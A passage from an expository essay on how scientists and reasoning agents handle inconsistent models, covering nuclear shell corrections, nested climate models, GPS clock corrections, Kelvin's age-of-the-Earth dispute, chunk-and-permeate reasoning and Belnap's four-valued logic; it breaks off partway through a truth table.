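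Aage Bohr, Niels Bohr's son, and Ben Mottelson had already connected the two. As *Beyond the Unified Model* (2017) explains, they realised that when the nucleus changes shape, the average pull on each nucleon changes shape with it. Physicists could then calculate energy levels for a stretched nucleus, but they had no reliable way to calculate its total energy until Vilen Strutinsky found one in 1966.

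1. Choose a shape and calculate the drop model's energy for it.
2. Calculate the shell model's energy levels for the same shape, and add up the energies of the nucleons that fill them.
3. Smooth the levels until the bunches and gaps disappear, and add up again.
4. Subtract the smoothed sum from the actual sum. The difference is the shell correction.
5. Add the shell correction to the drop model's energy, then repeat for other shapes.

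Suppose the actual sum is 5,006 MeV and the smoothed sum is 5,000 MeV. Neither sum is usable as the energy of the nucleus, but the 6 MeV difference is a useful correction to the drop model. The subtraction removes the average part, which the shell model gets wrong and the drop model already includes, so nothing is counted twice. For each shape, only this difference passes from the shell model to the drop model, not the assumption that nucleons move independently.

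The method soon explained fission isomers, which neither model had done. These are heavy nuclei that stay in an excited state for a while and then split, and experimenters had known of them since 1962. *Shell Structure and Orbit Bifurcations in Finite Fermion Systems* (Magner, Yatsyshyn and colleagues, 2010) reports that Strutinsky found a second dip in the energy of a typical heavy nucleus, about 3 MeV above the lowest state and at a much more elongated shape. A fission isomer is a nucleus caught in that dip, with an energy barrier on either side. Brack reports that the calculated barriers were usually within 1 or 2 MeV of the measured ones.

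Arkady Migdal's theory of strongly interacting particles gave Strutinsky reason to think that the fluctuations in a nucleus's energy come from its unevenly spaced energy levels. Later physicists tested the idea by applying the smoothing to more detailed calculations, and Magner and colleagues put the terms the method leaves out at less than about 1 MeV. *Rigorous proof of the Strutinsky energy theorem* (Qi, 2026) argues that the older justifications fell short of a proof and supplies one. It shows that a mismatch between the shell model's average pull and the real one affects the total energy only at second order, so halving the mismatch cuts the error to roughly a quarter. This holds only if the initial smooth density is already close to the nucleus's true density.

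Physicists now have a good explanation of why they can take this number from one model and use it in the other, but it is less clear how far they can rely on it for nuclei that nobody has measured. *Static Fission Properties of Even-Even Actinides within the Warsaw Macroscopic-Microscopic Model* (2025) uses a version of the method in which physicists adjust the drop part and the shell part largely independently. For elements 119 and 120, the drop part of the fission barrier disappears, according to *Formation of superheavy elements 119 and 120* (2026), so the shell correction has to supply the entire barrier. *Flat "Island of Stability" of Superheavy Nuclei* (2026) calculated barriers for 292 superheavy nuclei by a different, microscopic method, and the results challenge the pattern of shells that physicists had expected there.

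A model can also be right about one property of a nucleus and wrong about another. Magnesium-34 is elongated, and the textbook model treats an elongated nucleus as a drop whose surface can ripple. *Interpretation follows computation for deformed atomic nuclei* (Hagen and Papenbrock, 2026) calculates magnesium-34's excited states from the forces between nucleons and finds that the lowest new kind of excitation comes mainly from one neutron changing its orbit, rather than from a surface ripple. This is still a prediction, because experimenters have so far seen only the nucleus rotating in its ground state.

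### Whether the nuclear models really conflict

Physicists have more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, and most of them are incompatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains that the philosopher Margaret Morrison disputes Ronald Giere's view that scientific models are like perspectives, each showing some aspects of a thing and leaving out others. Two perspectives can differ without contradicting each other, as two photographs of a house can, but Morrison thinks the nuclear models do contradict each other. The drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object, though it is known to be a quantum one. Morrison concludes that this model is a useful instrument but should not be taken as a description of the nucleus. The shell model has the right kind of physics but does not always predict well, so predictive success is a poor guide to which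 model is true.

Massimi (2018) states in *Perspectival modeling* that two partly true models of the nucleus can coexist unless each ascribes to it an essential property that the other rules out. A realist might say that the drop model is approximately true about how fission releases energy and false about the nucleus being a fluid.

Nuclear theorists reply that both models are idealisations of one underlying theory. The textbook chapter *Potential-Energy Surfaces* derives the drop energy and the shell corrections from a single quantum treatment of many nucleons. On this account, the drop formula gives the smooth trend in the energy, and the shell corrections give the fluctuations around it.

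This reply seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't reconcile the pictures. No derivation can make nucleons both stick to their neighbours and move freely, and to that extent Morrison is right too. However, someone who needs to know the height of a barrier doesn't need the pictures.

The underlying theory cannot yet replace these models. In *The iconic 238U*, Scalesi, Duguet and Somà (2026) made the first calculation of uranium-238 from the forces between nucleons. Their binding energy is 3 percent too large, an error of 59 MeV. This is several times the error of the simple drop formula, though that formula's coefficients were fitted to measured nuclei. Much of the error would cancel in a comparison between two shapes, but the calculation is not yet reliable for the very elongated shapes that a nucleus passes through as it splits, so physicists still use the older combination of models.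 They learned when to use each model mainly by comparing both with many measured nuclei, and found that the models' failures followed a pattern.

### Climate models that overwrite each other

Climate scientists have a milder conflict between two models that agree about what air is but disagree about its temperature. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual valleys, but an engineer designing a culvert needs to know the heaviest flow a particular valley will produce.

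*Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science* (Brown 2017) describes several ways to get local detail from a global climate model. One is to use past statistical links between large weather patterns and local ones. This is easy, but it assumes the links will still hold if the climate changes. Another is to run a regional model, with smaller cells and shorter time steps, inside the global one. The regional model cannot compute what weather will arrive from outside its borders, so the software takes that from the global model.

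Say the global model advances in 30-minute steps and the regional model in 5-minute steps. After six regional steps, the software replaces the values in the regional model's outermost cells with averages from nearby points in the global model, giving closer points more weight. Suppose the regional model has 15°C in one of these cells, while the global model has 12°C at a point 20 kilometres away and 16°C at a point 60 kilometres away. If the nearer point counts three times as much, the new value is 13°C. The software also adjusts the next few rows of cells to soften the jump, and the regional model continues from the altered state.

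The computer briefly holds two temperatures for the same place and time. This causes no harm because the software has a fixed rule about which value to keep. Brown uses the case to illustrate chunk and permeate, a formal scheme that keeps inconsistent premises apart but lets selected results pass between them.

The rule makes sense because the global model covers the places storms come from, and the regional model includes the mountains they run into. Brown says climate scientists are right not to worry about the contradiction, because they understand both models' limits and no basic principle is at stake. But the values the regional model takes from the global model can still be wrong. If the global model places storms too far north, the regional model will produce detailed rainfall for misplaced storms.

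Brown also suggests that some systems, including the climate, are too complex for any single consistent model to be enough. The climate example is not the best support for this because, as Brown explains, scientists can avoid the contradiction by building one global model with smaller cells over the region of interest. They often prefer nesting because the single model is harder to build.

### Satellite clocks

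A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the satellites' clocks have to be extremely accurate.

Quantum theory explains why atomic clocks work. A caesium atom can switch between two particular states by absorbing radiation of one sharply defined frequency, which is the same for every caesium atom. Since 1967, the second has been officially defined as the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of that radiation.

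Engineers then use relativity to correct the clock's rate. A GPS satellite moves at about 3.9 kilometres per second, and moving clocks run slow, so its clock loses 7.2 microseconds a day. The satellite is also about 20,000 kilometres up, where gravity is weaker and clocks run faster, so its clock gains 45.8 microseconds a day. The net gain is 38.6 microseconds a day, long enough for light to travel more than 11 kilometres. Engineers compensate by setting the clock's 10.23 MHz signal slow before launch, at 10.22999999543 MHz.

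Not everyone trusted this correction at first. When a test satellite carried a caesium clock into orbit in 1977, engineers built in the correction but left it switched off for about twenty days. The clock ran fast by 4.425 parts in 10 billion, close to the 4.465 that relativity had predicted, and the engineers then switched the correction on.

Here relativity contributes only a factor for multiplying the frequency. Models often exchange results like this even when they don't conflict. Brown mentions George Airy's 1826 analysis of a pendulum clock, which used one model for the pendulum and another for the mechanism that pushes it. Airy passed forces from one model to the other and timings back, and both models relied on the same mechanics.

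Quantum theory and relativity are harder to reconcile. Bueno (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration*, calls the tension between them a prominent case of inconsistent theories. The conflict is specifically with general relativity, the theory of gravity. In its equations, the energy and momentum of matter at each place determine how space and time curve there, so they must have definite values. In quantum theory, a particle may have no definite position, which leaves no definite value to put into the equations. Special relativity, which accounts for the effect of the satellite's speed, is compatible with quantum theory, and physicists have long combined the two in quantum field theory.

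Physicists can put an average over a particle's possible positions into Einstein's equations. But if a measurement then finds the particle in one place, the average suddenly changes everywhere else, and the equations do not allow energy to vanish from one place and appear in another. Physicists can also treat gravity as a quantum force and calculate small corrections, though this method breaks down at distances of around 10⁻³⁵ metres. String theory and loop quantum gravity are two attempts at a complete theory, but no experiment has yet confirmed either.

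This conflict doesn't affect navigation. Earth's gravity makes the rate of time differ by less than one part in 10²⁵ between one side of an atom and the other, and the atom's own gravity is negligible. Engineers don't need to know how the conflict will be resolved to know that it is far too small to matter here.

### The age of the Earth

Nineteenth-century scientists had no such assurance about the age of the Earth, because two groups were estimating the same number by different methods.

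In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the Earth as a solid ball that had started out molten hot and had been cooling ever since. In such a ball the outer layer cools first. The longer it has been cooling, the thicker this layer is and the more gently the temperature rises with depth. If the starting temperature is T, the rise per foot near the surface is G, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, then the age is

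t = T²/(πκG²)

Kelvin took the Earth's initial temperature (T) as 7,000°F, the temperature gradient near the surface (G) as 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, and the thermal diffusivity of rock (κ) as 400 square feet per year. From these he calculated that the Earth's crust solidified 98 million years ago, with a range of 20 to 400 million to allow for uncertainty about the rocks.

Geologists estimated the Earth's age from the thickness of sedimentary rock and the rate at which sediment settles. In 1892 Archibald Geikie used a total thickness of 100,000 feet and rates between one foot in 730 years and one foot in 6,800 years, which gives 73 to 680 million years. This overlaps with Kelvin's earlier range, and many geologists had settled on about 100 million years. The serious conflict came as Kelvin narrowed his range, which reached 20 to 40 million years in 1897.

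Bueno uses "compartmentalization" to mean keeping conflicting theories to domains that do not overlap. That was not possible here, because both groups were dating the same planet. As Brown describes it, they used entirely different evidence and mostly carried on with their own work while they waited for someone to resolve the conflict. This was sensible, since geologists could keep working out the order in which rocks had formed without knowing the age of the oldest. But working separately gave nobody a reason to believe one figure over the other, and people tended to trust the methods of their own profession.

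John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, asked which of Kelvin's premises the answer depended on. In Kelvin's model, only the outer hundred kilometres or so have cooled much after 98 million years. After 4.5 billion years the cooled layer would be nearly seven times as thick, and the temperature near the surface would rise with depth by only 1°F in about 340 feet. Miners found a much steeper rise, which is why Kelvin thought the Earth was young. Perry pointed out in 1895 that if the hot interior could flow, it would keep carrying heat up to the base of a thin outer layer, and the rise would stay steep for far longer. The same measurements then allowed an age of two or three billion years. Kelvin admitted in a letter to Perry that the upper limit should perhaps have been 4 billion years instead of 400 million, but he still published the lower range in 1897.

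Radioactive dating eventually settled the matter. In 1956 Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to get an age of 4.55 billion years, and the current figure is 4.54 billion. Kelvin's more important mistake, which Perry had found, was to leave out the heat carried upwards by the Earth's mantle, whose rock is solid but flows very slowly. People often blame Kelvin's error on his not knowing about the heat that radioactivity produces, but including it would not have changed his answer much, because without this flow most of that heat would still be trapped far below the surface.

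The geologists were closer than Kelvin, but their 100 million years was still too low by a factor of about 45, partly because the sediment record has many gaps. Averaging would not have helped, because the mean of 30 million and 300 million years is 165 million, less than a twenty-fifth of the true age. Perry changed one premise at a time to see which change would remove the conflict, and got much closer without any new measurements of the Earth.

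## Accounts of how scientists used inconsistent assumptions piece by piece

Early quantum theorists used only a few results from classical electrodynamics and never wrote down a rule for choosing them. Philosophers have since tried to explain why choices like this worked. Some look for physical reasons to trust the chosen results, and others try to write out the reasoning as an exact procedure.

### Letting the physics choose

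Norton contrasts two ways of keeping a contradiction from implying every statement. In logic-driven control, scientists use a weaker logic that blocks some usual inferences, whatever the subject. In content-driven control, they keep ordinary logic and use what they know about the subject to decide which conclusions to trust. Norton sees little sign of logic-driven control in practice. Physicists working with inconsistent theories did not announce that they had dropped a rule of inference, and any reasons they gave for rejecting a conclusion were physical.

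Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom proposed a logic-driven scheme that lets a person accept P from one consistent collection of statements and Q from another without accepting "P and Q". Norton points out that the old quantum theorists did not reason this way. They combined two classical formulas with one quantum formula to derive Planck's law, which depended on all three. Rescher and Brandom's restriction would therefore have blocked the law as well as the absurd conclusions.

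Newtonian cosmology fits content-driven control better. In an infinite space evenly filled with matter, physicists can use the usual theorems to derive any force on a test mass. If the matter is at rest and all directions are alike, they can reject every answer except zero, because any other force would single out a direction. Symmetry is less help in the expanding universe of Milne and McCrea, where exactly one particle moves without accelerating. Physicists start instead with a finite ball of matter, for which Newton's theory gives a single answer. A mass m at distance r from the centre feels a force of (4/3)πGmρr, regardless of the ball's size. The resulting motion also agrees with general relativity.

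Norton raises the objection that someone who derives many conclusions from the same postulates and ignores all but one seems to be acting ad hoc. He answers that an inconsistent theory with a good record is probably close to some consistent theory that would predict about equally well. Physicists may not know what that corrected theory is, but they can often work out something about it, and they should trust only the conclusions it would share.

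This answers the charge only if the physicist has some reason, other than liking the result, for what they expect of the corrected theory. The argument from the finite ball gives one, because Newton's theory is consistent for finite amounts of matter and any replacement should agree with it there. The argument from symmetry is less safe, though it looks equally sound. Under Seeliger's repair, which makes gravity weaken faster at great distances, the pulls on a body add up to zero, and evenly spread matter at rest stays at rest. Under Malament's repair, two bodies a distance r apart accelerate towards each other at (4/3)πGρr, so the matter starts to collapse. That collapse is also symmetrical, since an observer on any body sees all the others falling inwards. General relativity without a cosmological constant also predicts collapse. A physicist who concluded from symmetry that the pulls add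 up to zero would therefore have wrongly expected a static universe.

So the choice need not be arbitrary, because other people can examine the reasons for it, although those reasons are partly guesses about a theory that nobody has developed yet.

### A consistent core in Planck's derivation

For Planck's law, Norton tried to write out the corrected theory. He argues that the physicists "extravagantly overcommitted themselves" by adopting all of classical electrodynamics, including continuous energies, when they needed only a short list of properties:

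1. Radiation has no rest mass.
2. It comes in types, each labelled by a frequency f.
3. Radiation of different frequencies and directions can mix and separate again without using or releasing energy, as sunlight does in a pair of prisms.
4. For radiation of one frequency travelling in one direction, the ratio of energy to frequency is the same for all steadily moving observers.
5. At each frequency, radiation can hold only the energies 0, q, 2q and so on, all equally probable to begin with.
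6. Radiation whose energy steps have size zero is ordinary classical radiation.

The first four, combined with thermodynamics, give Wien's displacement law. The fifth then gives the average energy at each frequency and forces q to equal hf. The sixth doesn't bring back the contradiction, because it only describes an imaginary kind of radiation for which h is zero. It supplies the factor 8πf²/c³, which doesn't depend on h and so also holds for real radiation. Multiplying this factor by the average energy gives Planck's law without assuming that real radiation has continuous energies. Norton conjectures that the list is consistent but does not prove it.

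The reconstruction also yields the rule that the physicists never stated. A classical result may be used in the quantum calculation only if it holds for every value of h. The formula u = (8πf²/c³) × U meets this condition, but the classical average energy, U = kT, is right only when h is zero.

An agent would want such a rule in advance, but applying it requires knowing what happens at other values of h. In 1905 physicists had derived these results only for h = 0. Norton offers the rule as a way to review their work afterwards, and accepts that it does not make the original derivations valid.

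### Saying less than the model says

Saatsi (2014), in *Inconsistency and scientific realism*, objects that Norton never explains in general what a "subtheory" is. As a scientific realist, Saatsi thinks that successful theories succeed because they get something right about the world. On Saatsi's account, an inconsistent model often goes wrong by attributing a detailed property to a thing when the model's successful predictions need only a vaguer property, which the thing really has.

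Early nineteenth-century physicists, for example, assumed that light was a longitudinal wave, vibrating along its direction of travel as sound does. Experiments on polarisation then showed that light could differ from one side to another, which a longitudinal wave cannot do. Many of the physicists' calculations needed only the assumption that light is some kind of wave. Weakening "longitudinal wave" to "wave" removes the contradiction and leaves those calculations intact. Saatsi admits that the two incompatible claims did not appear together in the same derivation, and regards Planck's law as the better example.

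Saatsi borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Smith in which a car mechanic uses the same idea before knowing the correct explanation. An engine makes a regular clicking sound, which in the mechanic's experience comes from a faulty bearing hitting the crankshaft. But a faulty bearing should lower the oil pressure, and the pressure is normal. The mechanic can keep the weaker claim that something is hitting the crankshaft, and look for other parts that could do so without lowering the oil pressure.

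An agent could likewise ask how much of each premise its own calculations use. The pressure calculation for the valve may need only the average density and speed in each small region to vary smoothly, which is possible even if the liquid is made of particles and isn't continuous. Weakening premises in this way can help the agent find a consistent set, but a weaker claim can still be false, as it would be if the clicking didn't come from the crankshaft.

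### Chunk and permeate

Brown and Priest took a more formal approach. Their paper *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004) sets out the scheme that Brown later applied to climate models. A chunk and permeate structure has three parts:

- **A consistent covering.** This is a set of chunks Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on, each consistent, which together contain all the premises.
- **A permeation relation, ρ.** For any two chunks, ρ(j, i) is the set of sentences that may pass from chunk j to chunk i.
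- **An output chunk.** The reasoner takes the final conclusions from here.

Write Cl(X) for everything that follows from X in classical logic. At the start, each chunk contains all the consequences of its own premises:

Γᵢ⁰ = Cl(Γᵢ)

At each later stage, a chunk receives whatever the other chunks have derived and ρ lets through, and the reasoner again draws all the consequences:

Γᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Cl(Γᵢⁿ ∪ ⋃ⱼ (Γⱼⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i)))

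A sentence follows from the structure if it appears in the output chunk at some stage. Each chunk uses ordinary logic. Keeping P and not-P in separate chunks prevents explosion, and whether they stay separate depends entirely on the choice of ρ.

School arithmetic gives a small example. The rule for adding fractions with equal denominators gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/2, whose numerator is 2. The general rule of cross-multiplying gives 4/4, whose numerator is 4. Since both are the same sum, it follows that 2 = 4. *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions* (Bergstra and Bethke, 2014) avoids this contradiction by splitting the assumptions into two chunks. The first contains the facts about numerators and denominators, and allows fractions to be added only when their denominators match. The second contains the rule that nk/mk equals n/m. Everything in the first chunk except the axioms about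 numerators and denominators may pass to the second, which is the output chunk. There, 4/4 equals 2/2, but 2 = 4 doesn't follow because no axiom specifies the numerator.

Bergstra and Bethke also prove that each chunk is consistent by describing a system of numbers in which all its sentences are true. For the first chunk, they treat a fraction as a pair of whole numbers. For the second, including what it receives, the ordinary rational numbers are enough. The drawback is that neither chunk has both the full rule for addition and a way of finding numerators.

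### The calculus and Bohr's atom in chunks

In the calculus, both chunks contain ordinary algebra, but the first includes the assumption that the increment o is not zero and the second includes the assumption that it is. For the rolling cart, the mathematician divides by o in the first chunk and gets "speed = 2x + o", then takes that equation to the second chunk, where o is zero and the speed is 2x.

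The permeation relation must block more than the statement that o is not zero. In the first chunk, it is also true that if 1 × o = 2 × o, then 1 = 2. In the second chunk, 1 × o and 2 × o are both zero, so letting this conditional through would prove that 1 = 2.

Berkeley had insisted that anyone who drops an assumption must drop all its consequences. Here the mathematician keeps one kind of consequence, under an explicit rule. This shows how people could use the method without deriving nonsense, but not why the consequence they kept is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* notes a close parallel with Robinson's consistent theory of infinitely small numbers, in which o is never zero and the last step rounds 2x + o to the nearest ordinary number.

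Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer (2017), in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, find conceptual and technical faults in the chunk and permeate version of the early calculus. They propose a logic in which a sentence passes from one chunk to another only on the assumption that this preserves consistency. Brown acknowledges that the original version covers Newton's calculus and that extending it to other early forms remains an open problem.

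*Chunk and permeate II* divides Bohr's theory of the atom into a quantum chunk and a classical chunk. The quantum chunk contains the equations for the electron's orbit, the condition that angular momentum comes in whole units of ħ, and the rule linking a drop in energy to a frequency. The classical chunk contains electrodynamics, including how light behaves in a spectroscope. To predict what a spectroscopist will see, one can take the classical chunk as the output. The quantum chunk gives the frequency of hydrogen's red line, and only the statement that hydrogen emits light of that frequency passes to the classical chunk. The classical chunk then gives the light's wavelength and the angle at which it leaves the grating.

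The claim that an electron circles without radiating must stay in the quantum chunk, and the law that accelerating charges radiate must stay in the classical one. Brown and Priest also check whether they can ignore special relativity. They can, because the fastest electron in their hydrogen atom moves at 2.2 × 10⁸ centimetres per second, less than 1 percent of the speed of light.

This reconstruction is tidier than Bohr's own reasoning. It starts with the complete condition on angular momentum, whereas Bohr fixed a constant in that condition by requiring agreement with classical theory for very large orbits. A more faithful version would also need to pass results about large orbits, and only those, from the classical chunk to the quantum one.

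A single transfer is enough in both examples, but Brown's reconstruction of nested climate models needs repeated transfers between the regional and global chunks. Whenever the values at the region's edge are due to be overwritten, the regional state goes to the global chunk for adjustment and returns under a new label. Because the labels differ, a cell's old and new temperatures do not contradict each other in the regional chunk.

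Priest later generalised the scheme so that each chunk can have its own language and even its own logic. *Localism in Logic* (Benito Monsalvo, 2017) explains that a sentence must then be translated as well as filtered. The valve agent would need a translation if its particle model had no term for pressure. An engineer could provide one by defining pressure as the average force of the particles on each square centimetre of pipe. The generalised scheme helps with models that have different ontologies, if somebody can supply the translation.

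Philosophers also disagree about what such a derivation justifies. Benham, Mortensen and Priest apply the scheme to the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, an infinitely narrow spike that encloses an area of exactly 1, which no ordinary function can do. In a note to their paper, Mortensen disagrees with Brown and Priest. People normally believe a conclusion because they believe all its premises, but here nobody can believe all the premises at once. Mortensen therefore regards chunk and permeate as a way of discovering results rather than proving them, and points out that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent version of the delta function until Laurent Schwartz found one.

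That seems right for pure mathematics. In physics, scientists can also trust a result because it has passed a test, as Bohr's ratio for the helium lines did.

### Why checking for consistency is not enough

*Chunk and permeate II* warns that if the logic is classical, it is disastrous to let a sentence into a chunk whenever it is consistent with what is already there. This is the natural automatic rule for an engineer who hopes to avoid choosing a permeation relation by hand.

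Let the first chunk be the continuous model of the liquid, which implies that the liquid has no gaps (P). Let the second chunk be the particle model, which implies not-P. Let Q be "opening the valve fully is safe", and suppose that the continuous model does not settle whether Q is true.

1. The particle model implies "if P, then Q", because classical logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false.
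2. This sentence is consistent with the continuous model, which leaves open that Q is true. It passes the check and enters the first chunk.
3. The first chunk already contains P, so Q follows.
4. The particle model also implies "if P, then not-Q". This passes the same check, and not-Q follows.

The first chunk now contains a contradiction and so implies everything. Both imported sentences passed the check because each is consistent with the continuous model separately, but adding both makes the model inconsistent. A chunk can avoid this problem only if it already implies either each sentence in its language or that sentence's negation, and no practical world model is that complete.

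Checking one sentence at a time, and updating the chunk after each, would prevent the contradiction, but the agent would still reach a conclusion without evidence. Once "if P, then Q" is in the chunk, the chunk implies Q, so "if P, then not-Q" fails the check. If the sentences had arrived in the opposite order, the agent would have concluded that opening the valve is unsafe. Its beliefs would be consistent either way, but the order of the sentences would determine its conclusion about safety, for which neither model had any evidence.

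A safer filter restricts the subject of the sentences it passes. For example, a filter that passes only figures for the pressure at a named point would block "if P, then Q". The receiving chunk could still imply a different pressure at that point, but an engineer can check for that conflict and decide in advance which figure to keep, as climate modellers do.

### Whether anyone accepted the contradictions

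Vickers doubts that there is much inconsistent science to explain. In *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), he recommends "theory eliminativism", in which the historian identifies the particular propositions that scientists used together and asks who was committed to them, rather than what belongs to a "theory". He concludes that many supposed cases turn out not to be inconsistent when studied this way, and that most of the rest matter little.

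Bangu's (2014) review of Vickers's book *Understanding Inconsistent Science* discusses the calculus. As a set of instructions, the calculus would be inconsistent only if it gave wrong answers or different answers to the same problem, and Vickers finds that it never did. A contradiction could arise only in the justification for those instructions. But Newton had an unpublished justification much like the modern one using limits, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who invented the calculus independently, treated infinitely small quantities as useful fictions. So neither man was committed to a quantity o that is both zero and not zero.

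Bangu counts only two real cases of inconsistency. One is Newtonian cosmology, on a particular reading. The other comes from the final years of the old quantum theory. Paul Ehrenfest's adiabatic principle implied that an atom in an allowed state stays in an allowed state if conditions change slowly enough. Spectroscopists also had a rule forbidding orbits in which the electron would swing back and forth through the nucleus. In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli showed that this rule conflicts with the adiabatic principle. Quantum mechanics replaced the old theory before anyone needed to repair it.

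Other reviewers count the book's real cases of inconsistency differently. Brown (2015), in *Peter Vickers*, reads the book as arguing that none of its examples is a real case of inconsistency in science, and calls this conclusion "rather deflating". Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, reports that Vickers does defend one, in classical electrodynamics. Physicists usually calculate the force on a moving charge using only the electric and magnetic fields of other charges, but Maxwell's equations imply that the charge's own field also exerts a force on it.

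Muller agrees with Vickers about most cases but not this one. Physicists often write "equals" when they mean "is very nearly", and a force that is very nearly zero creates no contradiction. This is a good defence of the physicists, but a computer program that stored the equation exactly as they wrote it would still contain the contradiction.

Muller also rejects theory eliminativism, Vickers's proposal to prevent confusion by dropping the word "theory". Muller replies that a little care prevents the confusion just as well, and that Vickers's argument would also require philosophers to give up "truth" and "value". Muller agrees with Vickers that paraconsistent logic adds no understanding of these cases, and fears that science would stall if scientists no longer treated a contradiction as a reason to change something.

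In the paper on climate models, Brown replies that Vickers answers a different question. Brown argues that, whatever Newton or Bohr privately believed, their calculations used incompatible premises at different steps, and we still need to explain why those calculations did not produce absurd results. Brown adds that it is unhistorical to explain the early successes by reading later, consistent theories back into them. This objection also applies to Norton's list of properties if the list is meant to describe what physicists were thinking in 1905, but not if it is meant to explain why their result was right.

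Vickers makes a strong case that few of these scientists were irrational. But Brown's question matters more for designing an agent, because a program can use a stored premise in a derivation whether or not anybody believes it.

### Who draws the chunks

Chunk and permeate does not tell an agent how to divide its premises. Brown states that there is no formal criterion for choosing the right covering, permeation relation or output chunk. Logicians find them by looking at inferences scientists made and accepted, then designing a structure that permits those inferences and blocks the ones scientists rejected.

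In Planck's case, the conclusion depends on which chunk is the output and what may pass into it. Suppose the classical assumptions are in one chunk and the quantum ones in another. If the quantum chunk is the output, and the formula u = (8πf²/c³) × U and Wien's displacement law may pass into it, the conclusion is Planck's law. If the classical chunk is the output and nothing passes into it, the conclusion is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which gives the oven infinite energy. Both structures fit the definition, and neither output contains a contradiction.

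The scheme would also fit failed arguments. Nicholson's electron rings could go in one chunk and the optics of gratings in another, with frequencies passing between them. The conflict that Bohr found in Nicholson's physics might require a third chunk. The output would be a set of spectral lines for nebulium, an element that does not exist, so being able to divide an argument into chunks is not evidence that it is reliable.

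An agent can avoid choosing one way to divide the premises by using forcing, a system that *Chunk and permeate II* attributes to the logicians P. K. Schotch and R. E. Jennings. The agent considers every way of dividing the premises into the smallest possible number of consistent groups, and accepts a conclusion only if every such division contains a group that implies it. This is safe but gives the agent little to work with. If two groups are enough, and the agent has separate conclusions about pressure, leakage and the strength of the pipes, it can infer only that some two of the three hold together, but not which two.

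Friend and Martínez-Ordaz (2018), in *Keeping Globally Inconsistent Scientific Theories Locally Consistent*, use diagrams to help choose chunks. Each claim has one point for "true" and another for "false", and lines join the values that can hold together. In their example of the atomic nucleus, the shell correction passes into the chunk that predicts fission, which also contains the liquid-drop model. To predict a nucleus's spin next, they switch the liquid-drop assumptions to false.

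They concede that the method is not completely effective outside rigid formal conditions, and that two different divisions may be equally good. They also consider only divisions that match how scientists already use their theories. An agent facing a valve setting that nobody has tried has no such practice to copy. It could look for a proof that its chunks are consistent, as Bergstra and Bethke did for fractions. But physicists in 1900 learned which radiation law to believe by measuring the radiation from a hot oven, and a consistency proof could not have replaced that measurement.

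## Logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything

At the 1911 Solvay conference on the new quantum ideas, the mathematician Henri Poincaré complained that physicists supported the same theory sometimes with classical mechanics and sometimes with hypotheses that contradicted classical mechanics. He reminded them that any proposition is easy to prove from two contradictory premises.

Meheus (2003), in *Inconsistencies and the Dynamics of Science*, quotes this remark but thinks the main danger is a reasonable-looking conclusion that depends on both halves of a contradiction and so has no real support. Absurd conclusions are less of a danger, because no sane scientist would infer from a contradiction about heat that the moon is made of blue cheese. For the valve agent, "this setting is safe" could be a reasonable-looking conclusion with no real support, and an overseer might see nothing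 wrong with it.

Chunk and permeate prevents this if somebody draws the chunks well. Other logicians have looked for rules of inference that are safe to apply to any collection of premises. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski required that such a logic not make contradictory theories trivial, that it be rich enough for practical reasoning, and that it make intuitive sense. A logic with no rules would meet the first requirement, so a logic must also be judged by how much useful reasoning it allows.

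### Keeping disagreeing speakers apart

Jaśkowski imagined a discussion in which one person asserts that everyone should have an equal share of wealth and another denies it. The discussion contains both a statement A and its negation, not-A, but nobody has asserted "A and not-A". Jaśkowski's logic doesn't allow the two to be combined, because it drops adjunction, the rule that derives "A and B" from the separate premises A and B. A statement holds in the discussion if it follows from what at least one speaker has said.

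If each of the two models of the liquid is treated as a speaker, this blocks the proof of explosion, because the last step combines a premise from each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explosion still holds for a single statement of the form "A and not-A". Everything therefore still follows when one speaker contradicts himself, or when an engineer has merged the agent's two models into one.

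Non-adjunctive logic severely limits an agent that needs to combine predictions from different models. Suppose a setting is acceptable if the pressure stays below 6 bar and fewer than 50 grains a minute leak through the filter. The continuous model predicts 5 bar and the particle model predicts 40 grains. Since neither model gives both figures, the agent can't conclude that the setting is acceptable. Rescher and Brandom's scheme has the same restriction, which is why Norton found that it would have blocked the derivation of Planck's law. Non-adjunctive logic is better suited to something like a database of opinion polls, where nobody wants to combine one person's answers with another's.

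### A computer with conflicting informants

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap, building on work by J. Michael Dunn, asked how a computer should reason if its information comes from several sources that are not entirely reliable. The sources could be people or sensors, and recent experiments have used a language model. For each basic sentence, the computer records whether any source has affirmed it and whether any has denied it. This gives four possible values: true (only affirmed), false (only denied), both, and neither.

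Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020) set out the case for this design in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*. Information is often missing, and contradictions can go unnoticed because checking a large collection for consistency is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. But a contradiction about one matter does not justify discarding good information about an unrelated one, so the computer's logic should not include explosion.

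*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (Jakl, 2025) explains each value as a pair that records whether there is evidence for a sentence and whether there is evidence against it. There is evidence for "A and B" if there is evidence for each part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against either part. There is evidence for "A or B" if there is evidence for either part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against each part. "Not-A" swaps the evidence for A with the evidence against it, so "true" becomes "false" and "false" becomes "true", while "both" and "neither" stay the same. These rules produce the following tables, with the value of A on the left and the value of B along the top.

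| A and B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
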